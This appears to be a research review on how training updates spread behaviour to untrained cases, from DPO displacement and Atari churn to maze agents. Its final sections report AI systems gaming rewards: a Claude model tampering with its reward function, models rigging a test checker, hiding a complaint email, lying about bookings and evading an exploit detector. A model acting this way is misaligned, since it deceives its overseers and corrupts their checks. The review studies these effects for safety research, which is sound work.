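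Training the classifier alone isolates the representation part, since the gradient part comes from the other layers. Tomihari did this for one pass through the training data, and the reward hardly improved. It rose substantially in the next pass, which trained all the weights at the same learning rate. When only the classifier was trained, the classifier rows that changed most were for tokens such as "Supplementary", the line break and the marker that ends a text. In ordinary training, the rows that changed most were mostly for content words. This fits Tomihari's view that useful learning depends on the gradient part, though the classifier is a small share of the weights, so training it alone had less room to improve the reward.

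### Confidence and diversity

A policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability. Tomihari argues that rewarding these tokens through the representation part makes the policy more confident in general, which would explain why models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning.

To test this, Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO for six epochs, using another model's scores as the reward. The entropy of the first token fell steadily, meaning the policy spread its probability over fewer options. Responses to the same prompt became more alike in content and style. The trained model's lead over the original shrank when each model could write several responses and keep the best. This suggests part of the improvement came from giving good answers more often, not from finding better ones. Training with RLOO gave similar results.

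These results fit the explanation but do not establish it. If every response to a prompt earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average, because the policy samples each token in proportion to its probability. Positive rewards alone therefore cannot make a policy more confident. Either the rewards must favour tokens the policy already prefers, or chance differences between small samples must pull it away from an even spread. Tomihari also found a first-token entropy of 1.52 after training on high-reward data and 2.44 after training on low-reward data. But this comparison does not include each group's entropy before training, so some of the gap may already have existed.

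### Closeness follows meaning only in part

In his doctoral dissertation, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren studied how training on one answer changes the probability of others. He fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. For 500 of these prompts, he tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response, including rephrasings of the trained answer, ungrammatical strings and sentences on unrelated subjects.

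Rephrasings of the trained answer at first became more likely because they were similar to it. As the trained answer approached its maximum probability, this effect weakened, and the rephrasings became less likely because probabilities must sum to one. In the toy calculation, tampering that had features (0.8, 0) became more likely and then less likely for the same reason. Ungrammatical strings became less likely from the start.

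So far, closeness matches what a human reader would expect, except that fluent text that did not answer the prompt also gained probability at first. Good answers to unrelated prompts kept gaining it for longer than random English sentences did, presumably because they resembled the trained answers in style.

Oddly, when an answer from the training data was paired with the wrong prompt, its probability under that prompt rose throughout training. Ren suggests that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers a question with a phrase that was correct in another context. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and the answers weren't new to the model, which had trained on each of them with the correct prompt.

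### When training moves probability to the opposite answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. It uses no reward during training, but each pair still pushes the preferred response's probability up and the other's down, much as policy-gradient training does with a rewarded and a penalized sample.

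DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, so other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. To study it in the simplest setting, they trained three models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows some of their results, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token at start | Lowest probability during training | Notable tokens that gained |
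|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless, because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalisation or a space in front. In the other three rows, some of the probability moved to words with a different or opposite meaning. None of these words was in the training pair.

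The gradient part of the kernel can explain this. Suppose, as Razin and colleagues do in their analysis, that training can move the features of a context freely. For two tokens in the same context, the gradient part is then just the inner product of their rows in the classifier. Training raises the preferred token and lowers the other, so the logit of any third token $z$ changes in proportion to

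$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{preferred}} - W_{\text{dispreferred}})$$

Suppose each row contains one number for how negative the word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Subtracting the number for the dispreferred token, "Never", from the number for the preferred token, "No", gives 1 − 2 = −1, so training shifts the features away from negative words. With a step size of 0.1, the logit of "No" falls by 0.1 and that of "Never" by 0.2, while that of "Yes" rises by 0.1. If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", they become 83.5%, 4.4% and 12.0%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" is the only word whose probability has risen.

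The illustration leaves out the representation part, which would directly raise "No" and lower "Never". If plain gradient steps trained only the classifier, the preferred token could never lose probability in this one-token setting, so the falls in the table point to the gradient part. Real rows have thousands of entries, and Razin and colleagues found that the difference between two rows often has a large component unrelated to the preferred token. Training can then shift probability to words that have little to do with either answer.

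**Longer responses.** For responses of several tokens, the features of the contexts matter too. Razin and colleagues summarize this in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the feature vectors at all positions in the preferred response and $S^-$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the two responses are closer to each other inside the model, and the theory predicts more displacement. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The preferred responses gained probability in the groups with low scores. In the groups with higher scores they lost probability, and the loss grew with the score. Two other measures, the number of edits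 needed to turn one text into the other and the similarity of the features at the end of the two responses, did not predict displacement.

The score also depends on length. Nearly all the inner products are positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms and counts as closer to the preferred one, regardless of its content.

Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals were preferred over compliant answers in the DPO training data. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model usually decided which one to prefer. After training, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on requests that were not in the training data.

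The refusal rates also fell when the training pairs consisted only of refusals. Training clearly made compliance more common without any compliant examples, although both models had already complied with some unsafe requests before training.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. This supports the score as an explanation for the drop, but pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores. The filter may therefore have worked partly by keeping the pairs that most directly showed the intended distinction.

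Reinforcement learning could shift probability in a similar way. If a policy answers an unsafe request with eight refusals that earn slightly different rewards, GRPO makes some refusals more likely and others less likely, and part of the gradient could move probability to compliance. But GRPO keeps sampling, so a good reward function penalizes compliant answers once they appear, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset never samples them.

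### The squeezing effect

Training can also move probability to unintended responses through Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, discussed earlier with penalties on unlikely options. The analysis in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* keeps the features fixed and trains only the classifier, so it describes the part that comes from the representation.

Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and an update penalizes the last one with step size times advantage equal to −0.1. The update lowers that answer's logit by 0.099 and raises the other logits in proportion to their answers' probabilities, by 0.07, 0.02 and 0.009. After the softmax, the probabilities are 71.2%, 19.3%, 8.6% and 0.86%. The most likely answer gains about 1.2 percentage points, of which only 0.14 come from the penalized answer and the rest from the two other answers, which received no penalty.

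Training can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of its competitors. Among the competitors, raising the largest logit has the most effect, so most of the increase goes to that logit.

The effect can spread to other contexts through the kernel. According to the dissertation, how much it spreads depends on how strong the squeezing is in the training context, how similar the other context is, and how confident the model already is in that context. The spread could make the model more confident in general, including about behaviour that received no penalty.

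Razin and colleagues objected that the one-step analysis cannot fully explain displacement. If an update penalises one token and rewards another equally in the same context, the changes to all the other logits cancel. According to the dissertation, this is correct, but the cancellation is usually incomplete. For example, if two responses begin "I think" and "I don't believe", then "think" and "don't" share a context, but the tokens after them follow different text, so the changes from those later tokens no longer cancel. Over many updates, rewarding several acceptable answers tends to spread probability among them, while penalties tend to concentrate it on answers the model already favours.

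In the first account, squeezing moves probability to whatever was already most likely, which makes untried behaviour rarer. In the second, the gradient part can move probability to an unlikely word whose row in the classifier happens to lie in the right direction, which can make untried behaviour more common.

Ren's dissertation also applies the analysis to single tokens in GRPO. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a solution ends in a wrong answer, it penalizes the correct steps along with the mistake. Ren uses an influence score to group the tokens of such responses and identifies a group that is harmful to penalize. A method based on this improved average results for several Qwen2.5 models on selected mathematics benchmarks. Measuring closeness only between whole responses can therefore hide opposing effects within one response.

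### Assuming that right answers are alike

These measurements contrast with the assumption behind TraPO, a method by Yang and colleagues, that correct answers to similar questions have aligned gradients, which are unrelated to the gradients of wrong answers. Under this assumption, how close two responses are depends on whether they are correct.

Positive inner products between features do not refute this assumption, because the kernel also depends on which tokens each response contains. But the refusal experiment is a reason to doubt it. If refusals and compliant answers were unrelated in the way the assumption says right and wrong answers are, training on refusals alone would have had little direct effect on compliance.

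Yang and colleagues pick training data by tracking how the share of correct attempts at each question changes over the epochs. They do not use the assumption directly because they consider it impractical to relate answers to different questions through the model's features. They argue that if two questions have aligned gradients, their success rates will follow similar paths. The method also relies on the reverse being true, but two questions could improve at the same pace for unrelated reasons.

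In their experiments, GRPO on 1,000 mathematics problems with known answers raised the average score of the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three benchmarks outside mathematics from 15.4% to 52.1%. Before this training, the model scored 18.2% and 11.1% on two of these benchmarks, which mostly offer four choices per question, so guessing would be expected to score about 25%. It was probably failing to give its answers in a usable form. Learning to present an answer properly would help on every subject, and the instruction-tuned version of the model scored 43.0% without this training. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a shared answer format rather than a shared understanding of what makes an answer correct.

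Model features can also represent much broader things than a token or a format, such as a persona (a consistent character the model adopts).

### When the kernel approximation holds

We can use one kernel to predict the result of a whole training run, rather than a single small update, only if the kernel stays roughly constant as the weights change. It stays exactly constant only in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks. In a real network the kernel depends on the current weights, so researchers call it empirical.

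For language models, Tomihari cites work by Malladi and colleagues, first released in 2022. They found, in theory and in experiments, that supervised fine-tuning behaves as the kernel predicts when the task is written as a prompt for the model to complete. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a small error in predicting the policy also affects the prediction of which samples it learns from next.

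The CHES results are indirect evidence that measurements of the starting model can predict some effects of short training runs. Razin and colleagues computed the score before training, using a simplified theory that treats features as free parameters. It still correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much displacement would occur in each, but it did not predict which responses would gain probability.

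Other evidence suggests that the kernel can change in ways that matter. The gradient part includes the classifier, and Tomihari found that during GRPO the classifier finishes changing before the other layers do. The average size of its rows stayed the same to four decimal places, so the changes were small. Yet after an epoch that trained only the classifier, the first epoch of full training raised reward more than ordinary GRPO did. Tomihari attributes this to a more informative gradient part. The extra epoch may also have helped in other ways, but if Tomihari is right, even a small change to the classifier can affect what the model learns next.

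These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. After a much longer run, a kernel measured at the start may be a poor guide to which behaviours are close.

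## How much does behaviour change outside the training data in game-playing and maze agents?

Game-playing agents are small and take little compute to train, so researchers can measure how their behaviour changes outside the training data more directly than in language models. They can compare an agent's choices before and after a single update, in situations the update did not use. They can also train hundreds of agents and test them all on objects that never appeared in training.

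### Policy churn in Atari agents

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how much one update changes the behaviour of agents playing 15 Atari video games. These agents were value-based, meaning that their network estimates how much future reward each action would bring instead of learning a policy directly. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. Each update adjusts the network's weights to make its estimates more accurate for a small batch of stored moves.

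One of the agents, DoubleDQN, learned from batches of 32 moves drawn from a store of a million. Schaul and colleagues sampled states from the store and found that a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of them, although almost none of the sampled states can have been in the batch. In R2D2, a larger agent with a memory and batches of 2,560 moves, a single update changed the greedy action in about 6% of states. They named this effect policy churn.

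More than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original algorithm, estimated how many updates it would take for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. Their answers ranged from one to a million, with a median of 1,000.

DoubleDQN makes about ten million updates in a full run, so at this rate its greedy action changes about a million times in each state. Most of these changes do not improve its play. In the game Pong, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states after the agent's score had stopped rising.

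In most games, the share of states where R2D2's action differed from the starting policy's levelled off somewhere between 20% and 60%, and it was little higher after 100 updates than after 20. If each update permanently changed the action in a random 6% of states, nearly every state would have a different action after 100 updates, so many of the changes must be flips back and forth in the same states.

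### What causes churn

To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally on five games for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the training at a time. Churn stayed high when a frozen copy of the agent supplied all the data, although they had first suspected that churn arises because the agent's data change with its behaviour. Churn also stayed high when the network learned from the rewards that actually followed each move, instead of from targets based on its own shifting estimates.

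Freezing every layer of the network except the last was the only change that sharply reduced churn. The agent then computes its estimates from fixed features, like the simple shared-feature policy in the worked example. Most of the churn therefore depends on training the layers that compute the features, and sharing features is not enough to produce churn on this scale. In a language model, training those layers is the source of the gradient part of the kernel.

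Small gaps between action values also contribute to churn. If the best action has an estimated value of 1.00 and the next best 0.99, a tiny error can reverse their order. Advantage Learning, a training method that widens these gaps by lowering the estimates for all but the best action, reduced churn substantially. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, churn late in training was concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference. The actions that decided whether the paddle caught the ball changed less and less often.

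Schaul and colleagues concluded that churn needs both noisy updates and a deep network in which each update can affect every state and action. A deep network alone does not seem to be enough. When they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, its label for an average image changed only about ten times over thousands of updates.

### Churn as exploration

Value-based agents usually take a random action now and then to try things they would not otherwise choose. DoubleDQN does so 1% of the time. Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions after the first 2% of training, and the agent still played well in many games. In another test, they kept the random actions but removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by having an old copy of the network, updated only every 120,000 frames, choose the moves. This sometimes lowered the score. When they removed both, performance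 collapsed in most games.

Churn was a less reliable substitute for random actions in R2D2, which did worse without them in about half the games. DoubleDQN produced far more churn than it needed, since refreshing the copy only about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

These results show that updates on some states can lead an agent to try actions in other states that it would not otherwise have tried there, without any reward for those actions. But the actions themselves were not new, since the agent had at most 18 joystick moves to choose from and had used all of them many times elsewhere.

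### Churn in policy networks

The 10% figure may not apply to policy-gradient methods, because a greedy agent can switch actions entirely after a small change in its estimates. Suppose the estimates for two actions are 1.00 and 0.99, and an update raises the second to 1.01. A greedy agent switches from always taking the first action to always taking the second. If the same numbers were the logits of a softmax policy, the probability of the second action would rise only from 49.75% to 50.25%. Many policy-gradient methods also limit how much the policy can change in one round of training.

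For these reasons, Schaul and colleagues thought that agents with an explicit policy might churn much less. But in a preliminary test of IMPALA, an agent that trains a policy together with a value estimate, they found a similar amount of churn on several Atari games. The churn fell to zero only as they reduced the learning rate to zero.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, studied churn in a wider range of agents, mostly simulated robots learning to walk or run. They define churn as the average change in a network's output on inputs outside the training batch. To first order, churn follows the same kernel formula as the spread of an update from one response to another in a language model.

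PPO showed clear churn (changes in its policy on states outside the current batch) in these tasks, and larger networks showed more. Churn weakens PPO's clip, which covers only the current batch. Suppose the clip's margin is 20% and earlier steps have made an action in one state 15% more likely. If a later step on other states raises the action's probability by another 10%, it is now 26.5% more likely than at the start of the round (1.15 × 1.10 = 1.265), which exceeds the margin.

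Tang and Berseth then added a penalty on changes in the policy's output for a second random batch of states. This reduced churn and usually raised scores. With a network four times the usual width, the penalty raised the average score after ten million steps from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid robot. The improvement suggests that much of the change in other states was harmful in these tasks. But the penalty also restrains the policy more generally, and lowering the learning rate helped the larger networks too, so preventing unwanted changes in other states may not explain the whole gain.

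The robots' actions are continuous, so Tang and Berseth measured how far the outputs moved rather than how often the preferred action changed, and the results can't be compared directly with the 10% for Atari. They report that TD3 and SAC, which train a policy to follow the slope of a learned value estimate, churned less than DoubleDQN. They suggest this is because these methods use separate networks for the policy and the values, or because the robot tasks are smoother than the games.

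PPO can also go wrong through its value estimates, which it uses to calculate advantages. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in Four Rooms, a small grid world. The agent's value network generalized badly and overestimated the states in one corner, so the agent explored that corner too much. It ended up with a route that avoids the bottom room, although the best route goes through it. A version that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it found the best route. The value network's generalization changed which sampled actions counted as successes, and PPO then reinforced those actions as usual.

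### Maze agents choosing between objects

Churn measurements show that behaviour changes outside the training data, but not whether the changes follow a pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for one by training 298 agents with PPO in small mazes. Each agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that did not reach one.

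The goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which gave 96 more. The remaining 190 agents came from an extension of the experiment that trained agents with distractors, objects that earn no reward.

Every agent was tested in mazes with two objects, for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects. The set included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. The result of each episode was the object the agent reached first, or neither if it reached none within 200 steps. Most of these choices had never come up in training. For example, an agent trained only on red crosses never had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, so no reward had directly shaped that choice.

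**Coherent preferences.** Each agent's preferences between objects were mostly consistent. An inconsistent agent might prefer a red ring to a blue cross, a blue cross to a black plus, and a black plus to a red ring. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Using scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure doesn't measure whether the agents went for the objects their trainers would have wanted.

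Earlier studies had found goal misgeneralization in game-playing agents, meaning that the agents competently pursued goals their trainers did not intend. Brown and Young asked more generally which preferences a given course of training produces.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across all the agents trained on a single goal, the cross had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Earlier research found that image-recognition networks of this type tend to rely on shape, so a different kind of network might generalize differently from the same rewards.

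Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although these no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

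### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals, without looking inside the agent's network of 4.8 million weights. Each object has a list of features $\phi$, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for everything else. The value of the object to the agent is

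$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here $w$ is a list of ten numbers that change during training, and $S$ is a fixed table that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. When the maze contains two objects, the model applies softmax to their two values and a value of zero for reaching neither.

The model simulates each stage of training by moving $w$ in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. A term for uncertainty, with weight $\tau$, stops the probability from going all the way to 1. If $w$ starts at zero and the agent trains on goal $g$ until $w$ stops changing, the value of any other object $\phi'$ becomes

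$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot S S^\top \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot S S^\top \phi_g}$$

Much like the kernel, the matrix $SS^\top$ measures how similarly the network represents different features. Training on one object raises the value of another in proportion to their similarity, or lowers it if the similarity is negative.

Brown and Young estimated $S$ and $\tau$ from the agents' choices. The table below uses their published estimates to calculate the values of four objects after three courses of training. For simplicity, the example starts $w$ at zero, although they estimated a slightly negative starting value.

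| Object | Red cross only | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | −0.24 | 0.28 |
| Red ring | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Blue ring | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.26 |

After an agent trains only on red crosses, the blue cross has a higher value than the red ring. In a maze with both, the model predicts that the agent reaches the blue cross in about 50% of episodes, the red ring in 29% and neither in 21%. The value of the blue ring, which shares neither colour nor shape with the red cross, falls slightly below zero.

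The order is reversed for an agent that trained on red diamonds first. When the second stage starts, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red. Training only has to raise that value by 0.83 instead of 1.43, so the value of crosses in general rises less. A real PPO agent probably behaves this way for a similar reason. If it already heads for red objects, it collects most of the reward from the start, so its advantages are small and its weights change little. Some of the agents showed no drop in reward when their goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing.

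Brown and Young measured the model's error as the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for giving all three outcomes equal probability. Elo-style scores calculated separately from each agent's own choices, which use far more information, had an error of 0.092. The model therefore closes nearly four fifths of the gap between uniform guessing and the Elo-style scores, using 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents.

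It also predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Counting only the episodes in which the agent reached an object lowered this to 79.03%. That calculation presumably includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object, which makes its preference harder to predict.

The predictive model's error hardly rose, to 0.153, on training sequences left out of the fitting. When fitted only to agents with one goal, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two, though less accurately (0.185). A version that ignored every training stage except the last had an error of 0.204, which supports the finding that early goals persist. However, a version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model. Either the order of the goals accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents, or the model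 does not describe its effect correctly.

These results come from one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of task, with a single training run for each agent. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits objects defined by a colour and a shape, but may not suit more complicated goals.

### Directed and undirected spread

Churn and the maze preferences are both forms of spread. Churn is undirected, so it raises the probability of an untried behaviour in some updates and lowers it in others. In the maze agents, the probability keeps changing in the same direction because the untried behaviour shares a feature with the rewarded ones, which makes the spread directed.

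Over a long run, updates that all push in the same direction have a much larger effect than updates with random signs. Suppose each of 10,000 updates changes the log-probability of an untried act by 0.001. If the sign is random each time, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. An act with a probability of one in a million would stay at about one in a million. If every change is positive, the total is 10, and the probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 2%. In practice the rise would usually be smaller, because advantages shrink as the policy gets better at earning the reward.

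Directed spread can therefore make a very unlikely strategy likely enough to try, whereas churn matters mainly for actions already close to being chosen. Churn can give such an action its first few samples. Schaul and colleagues suggest that it could also help agents explore longer sequences of actions, because a changed network behaves consistently from one moment to the next, while random actions tend to undo each other. They did not test this separately.

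Behaviour outside the training data usually changes through a mixture of random and directed spread. In TD3 and SAC, Tang and Berseth found that changes in the policy on states outside the batch tended to raise the estimated value of its actions there. Random changes would not be expected to do this, so part of what they measured as churn was directed and apparently useful. The maze results are stronger evidence of directed spread, because the agents' untrained preferences could be predicted from a list of training goals. This would not be possible if those preferences came only from random changes.

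The maze agents still walked to an object, as they had practised, and only the object was new. An agent that tampers with its reward after practising milder gaming would be taking a different kind of action.

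## Does rewarding mild gaming lead models to forms of gaming they have never tried?

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2024. They rewarded one of the company's Claude models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other mild gaming, then moved it on to tasks with more serious loopholes. Finally, they tested whether it would alter its own reward function, which no earlier task had rewarded. It did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This account is second-hand. The count comes from Turner's December 2025 discussion of the experiment, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describes the training.

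Turner thinks the result supports the reinforcement view, because the reward function was plainly broken and the model still tampered with it in only about one trial in 4,000. Wang and colleagues describe the same experiment as escalation, in which success at easy gaming made the model more likely to attack the scoring later, up to tampering it had never practised.

A tampering rate of 0.024% is far too low for a model that pursues reward above everything else, but it could still be a large increase. If the model would have tampered once in a million trials before the training, the training made tampering about 240 times as likely. At the new rate, the model would tamper about 24 times in another 100,000 trials, often enough for training to reinforce tampering directly if it earned reward.

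Testing whether the rewards for mild gaming caused the tampering requires comparing the model with a copy trained for just as long on the same tasks, but with scoring that gaming could not exploit. Comparing the model with its starting point is a weaker test, since any long training might make a model more likely to edit files or less likely to refuse.

Suppose the copy also went through 33,000 trials. If it never tampered, all eight cases would be in the other model, which would happen only once in 256 times if both models were equally likely to tamper. If it tampered three times, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time, and the experiment would show little. Neither Turner nor Wang and colleagues give a rate for a comparison model, so we cannot settle the question from their reports.

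Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies by how well their tests measured what they claimed to measure. They count the spread from simple gaming to reward tampering as positive evidence, and note that it persisted despite standard countermeasures. But they grade the evidence on reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", because the rates are low and nobody has confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions. This grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

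### Transfer between multiple-choice tasks

Also in 2024, a team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested transfer in tasks where gaming was much more common. They wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which the highest-scoring answer was not the honest or helpful one.

The model trained on four sets, in which it scored by agreeing with a user's opinion, agreeing with a user's factual mistake, confirming people's false beliefs about what had happened, or picking the answer that the prompt showed the grader would score highest.

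The team used the other four sets only for testing and considered their forms of gaming more serious. In two, the model could win approval or reward by acting unethically. In another, it chose between a good program and one that merely listed the answers to a faulty set of tests. In the last, it sorted a person's email and could hide a message complaining about the model's conduct.

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration. The model answered each question five times, a scoring rule picked the best answer, and the team fine-tuned the model on it. They ran 15 rounds, with 100 questions from each training set per round. The method resembles a policy gradient in which the best of five answers has a positive advantage and the other four have an advantage of zero, so it reinforces only what the model produced. It also amplifies gaming quickly. If a model games a question 20% of the time,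 at least one of five answers will be gaming 67% of the time, and that answer becomes the training example.

After the training, the model gamed the four test sets 2.6 times as often on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email task to 19 points for the choice between programs. The model wrote its reasoning in a scratchpad that was not scored, and another model annotated samples of it. After training, the model referred more often in its reasoning to what the user believed and how the answer would be scored.

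In a second experiment, the team trained a model on answers that GPT-4 had written while playing an approval-seeking assistant. On sets left out of the training, the model gamed 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best comparison model. One comparison model, trained on honest, helpful answers to the same questions, also gamed more than the untrained model in most settings. The team suggests that fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards, and that practice may teach it how to answer this type of question. The first experiment compared the model only with its starting point, so the 2.6-fold increase may include some of this general effect.

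A smaller experiment on sycophancy had a tighter control. The team collected GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers to questions about opinions, then fine-tuned one copy on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unselected answers. The copy trained on agreeing answers gamed more than the other on every set except two, choosing between programs and the email task, which looked least like the training questions. This fits the account that gaming spreads through shared features.

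The untrained model sometimes chose the gaming answers too, since each took only a single letter. At least half of the training questions rewarded gaming, a far higher share than in ordinary training. The results show that rewarding one kind of gaming can make another kind more common when the model already does it fairly often. They are weaker evidence about acts as rare as tampering with a reward function.

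### From flattery to code and back

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports a similar effect in models optimized for user approval, whose harmful behaviour sometimes carried over to entirely different settings. One model, trained on conversations in which it gave people advice, consistently lied about bookings when it acted as a booking assistant.

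Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured whether training a model in sycophancy changes how often it games programming tests, and the reverse. They used PPO to train the model to exploit a fixed reward model, a network that scores answers. After training on sycophancy alone, the share of programming answers that gamed the tests rose from 4.2% to 28.3%. After training on code gaming alone, the rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

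These effects are large for behaviours that have little in common on the surface. But the starting rates come from the model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not rule out that a model trained on a reward it could not exploit might also have become more sycophantic. The training also rewarded the model for getting past a detector of exploitative answers, so the model practised evading a check as well as the one kind of gaming. This may have helped gaming spread to other behaviours, and ordinary training has no such reward.

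Comparisons between released models are harder to interpret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests closely related models on identical multi-step tasks that require tools, and finds that models trained with more reinforcement learning exploited the scoring substantially more often. But outsiders do not know which loopholes these models encountered in training, so the models may have practised the same exploits there.

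### A task with an exact measure of gaming

Gaming is hard to measure in most tasks because someone has to judge whether the model really did what its developers wanted. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a program can check this exactly. It uses the arithmetic game Countdown, where a player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 23, the player could answer 3 × 5 + 8.

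The model receives two files. One states the problem and has a blank for the answer, and the other holds the program that checks it. The model returns both files and can change either. Two rewards then measure the result:

- The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checking program accepts the returned answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, and 0 otherwise.

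If the model changes the target to 16 and answers 3 + 5 + 8, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Khalifa and colleagues define reward hacking as this combination. They trained the model on the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only to measure the outcome.

They first trained eight models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, with no other preparation. Each model made eight attempts at a problem. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the arithmetic instead.

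A model makes at most 160,000 attempts in five passes through 4,000 problems. If it would produce an exploit once in a million attempts, the chance of at least one during the run is about 15%. Honest answers also earned the full reward, so each correct one reinforced honest work. A model can therefore go a whole run without finding a loophole, and practice at the honest task did not lead these six models to it.

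### The effect of a few bad examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward, as a developer without access to the true reward would. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were exploits, because o4-mini occasionally rigged the check when it could not find an answer. In *School of Reward Hacks*, by contrast, researchers deliberately filled most of a training set with examples of gaming.

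After this fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, models that had previously resisted began to exploit the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited it in 80–90% of attempts at their peak during training and in over 96% in the final evaluation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the examples, hacking by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed near zero throughout.

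The reason is probably how often the exploit appears in a batch. If a model copied it at the same 1.2% rate, a batch of 32 problems with eight attempts at each would contain about three exploits. On a problem where every honest attempt failed, a single exploit would have the same large advantage as the lone success in the earlier group of eight, so the next batch would contain more exploits.

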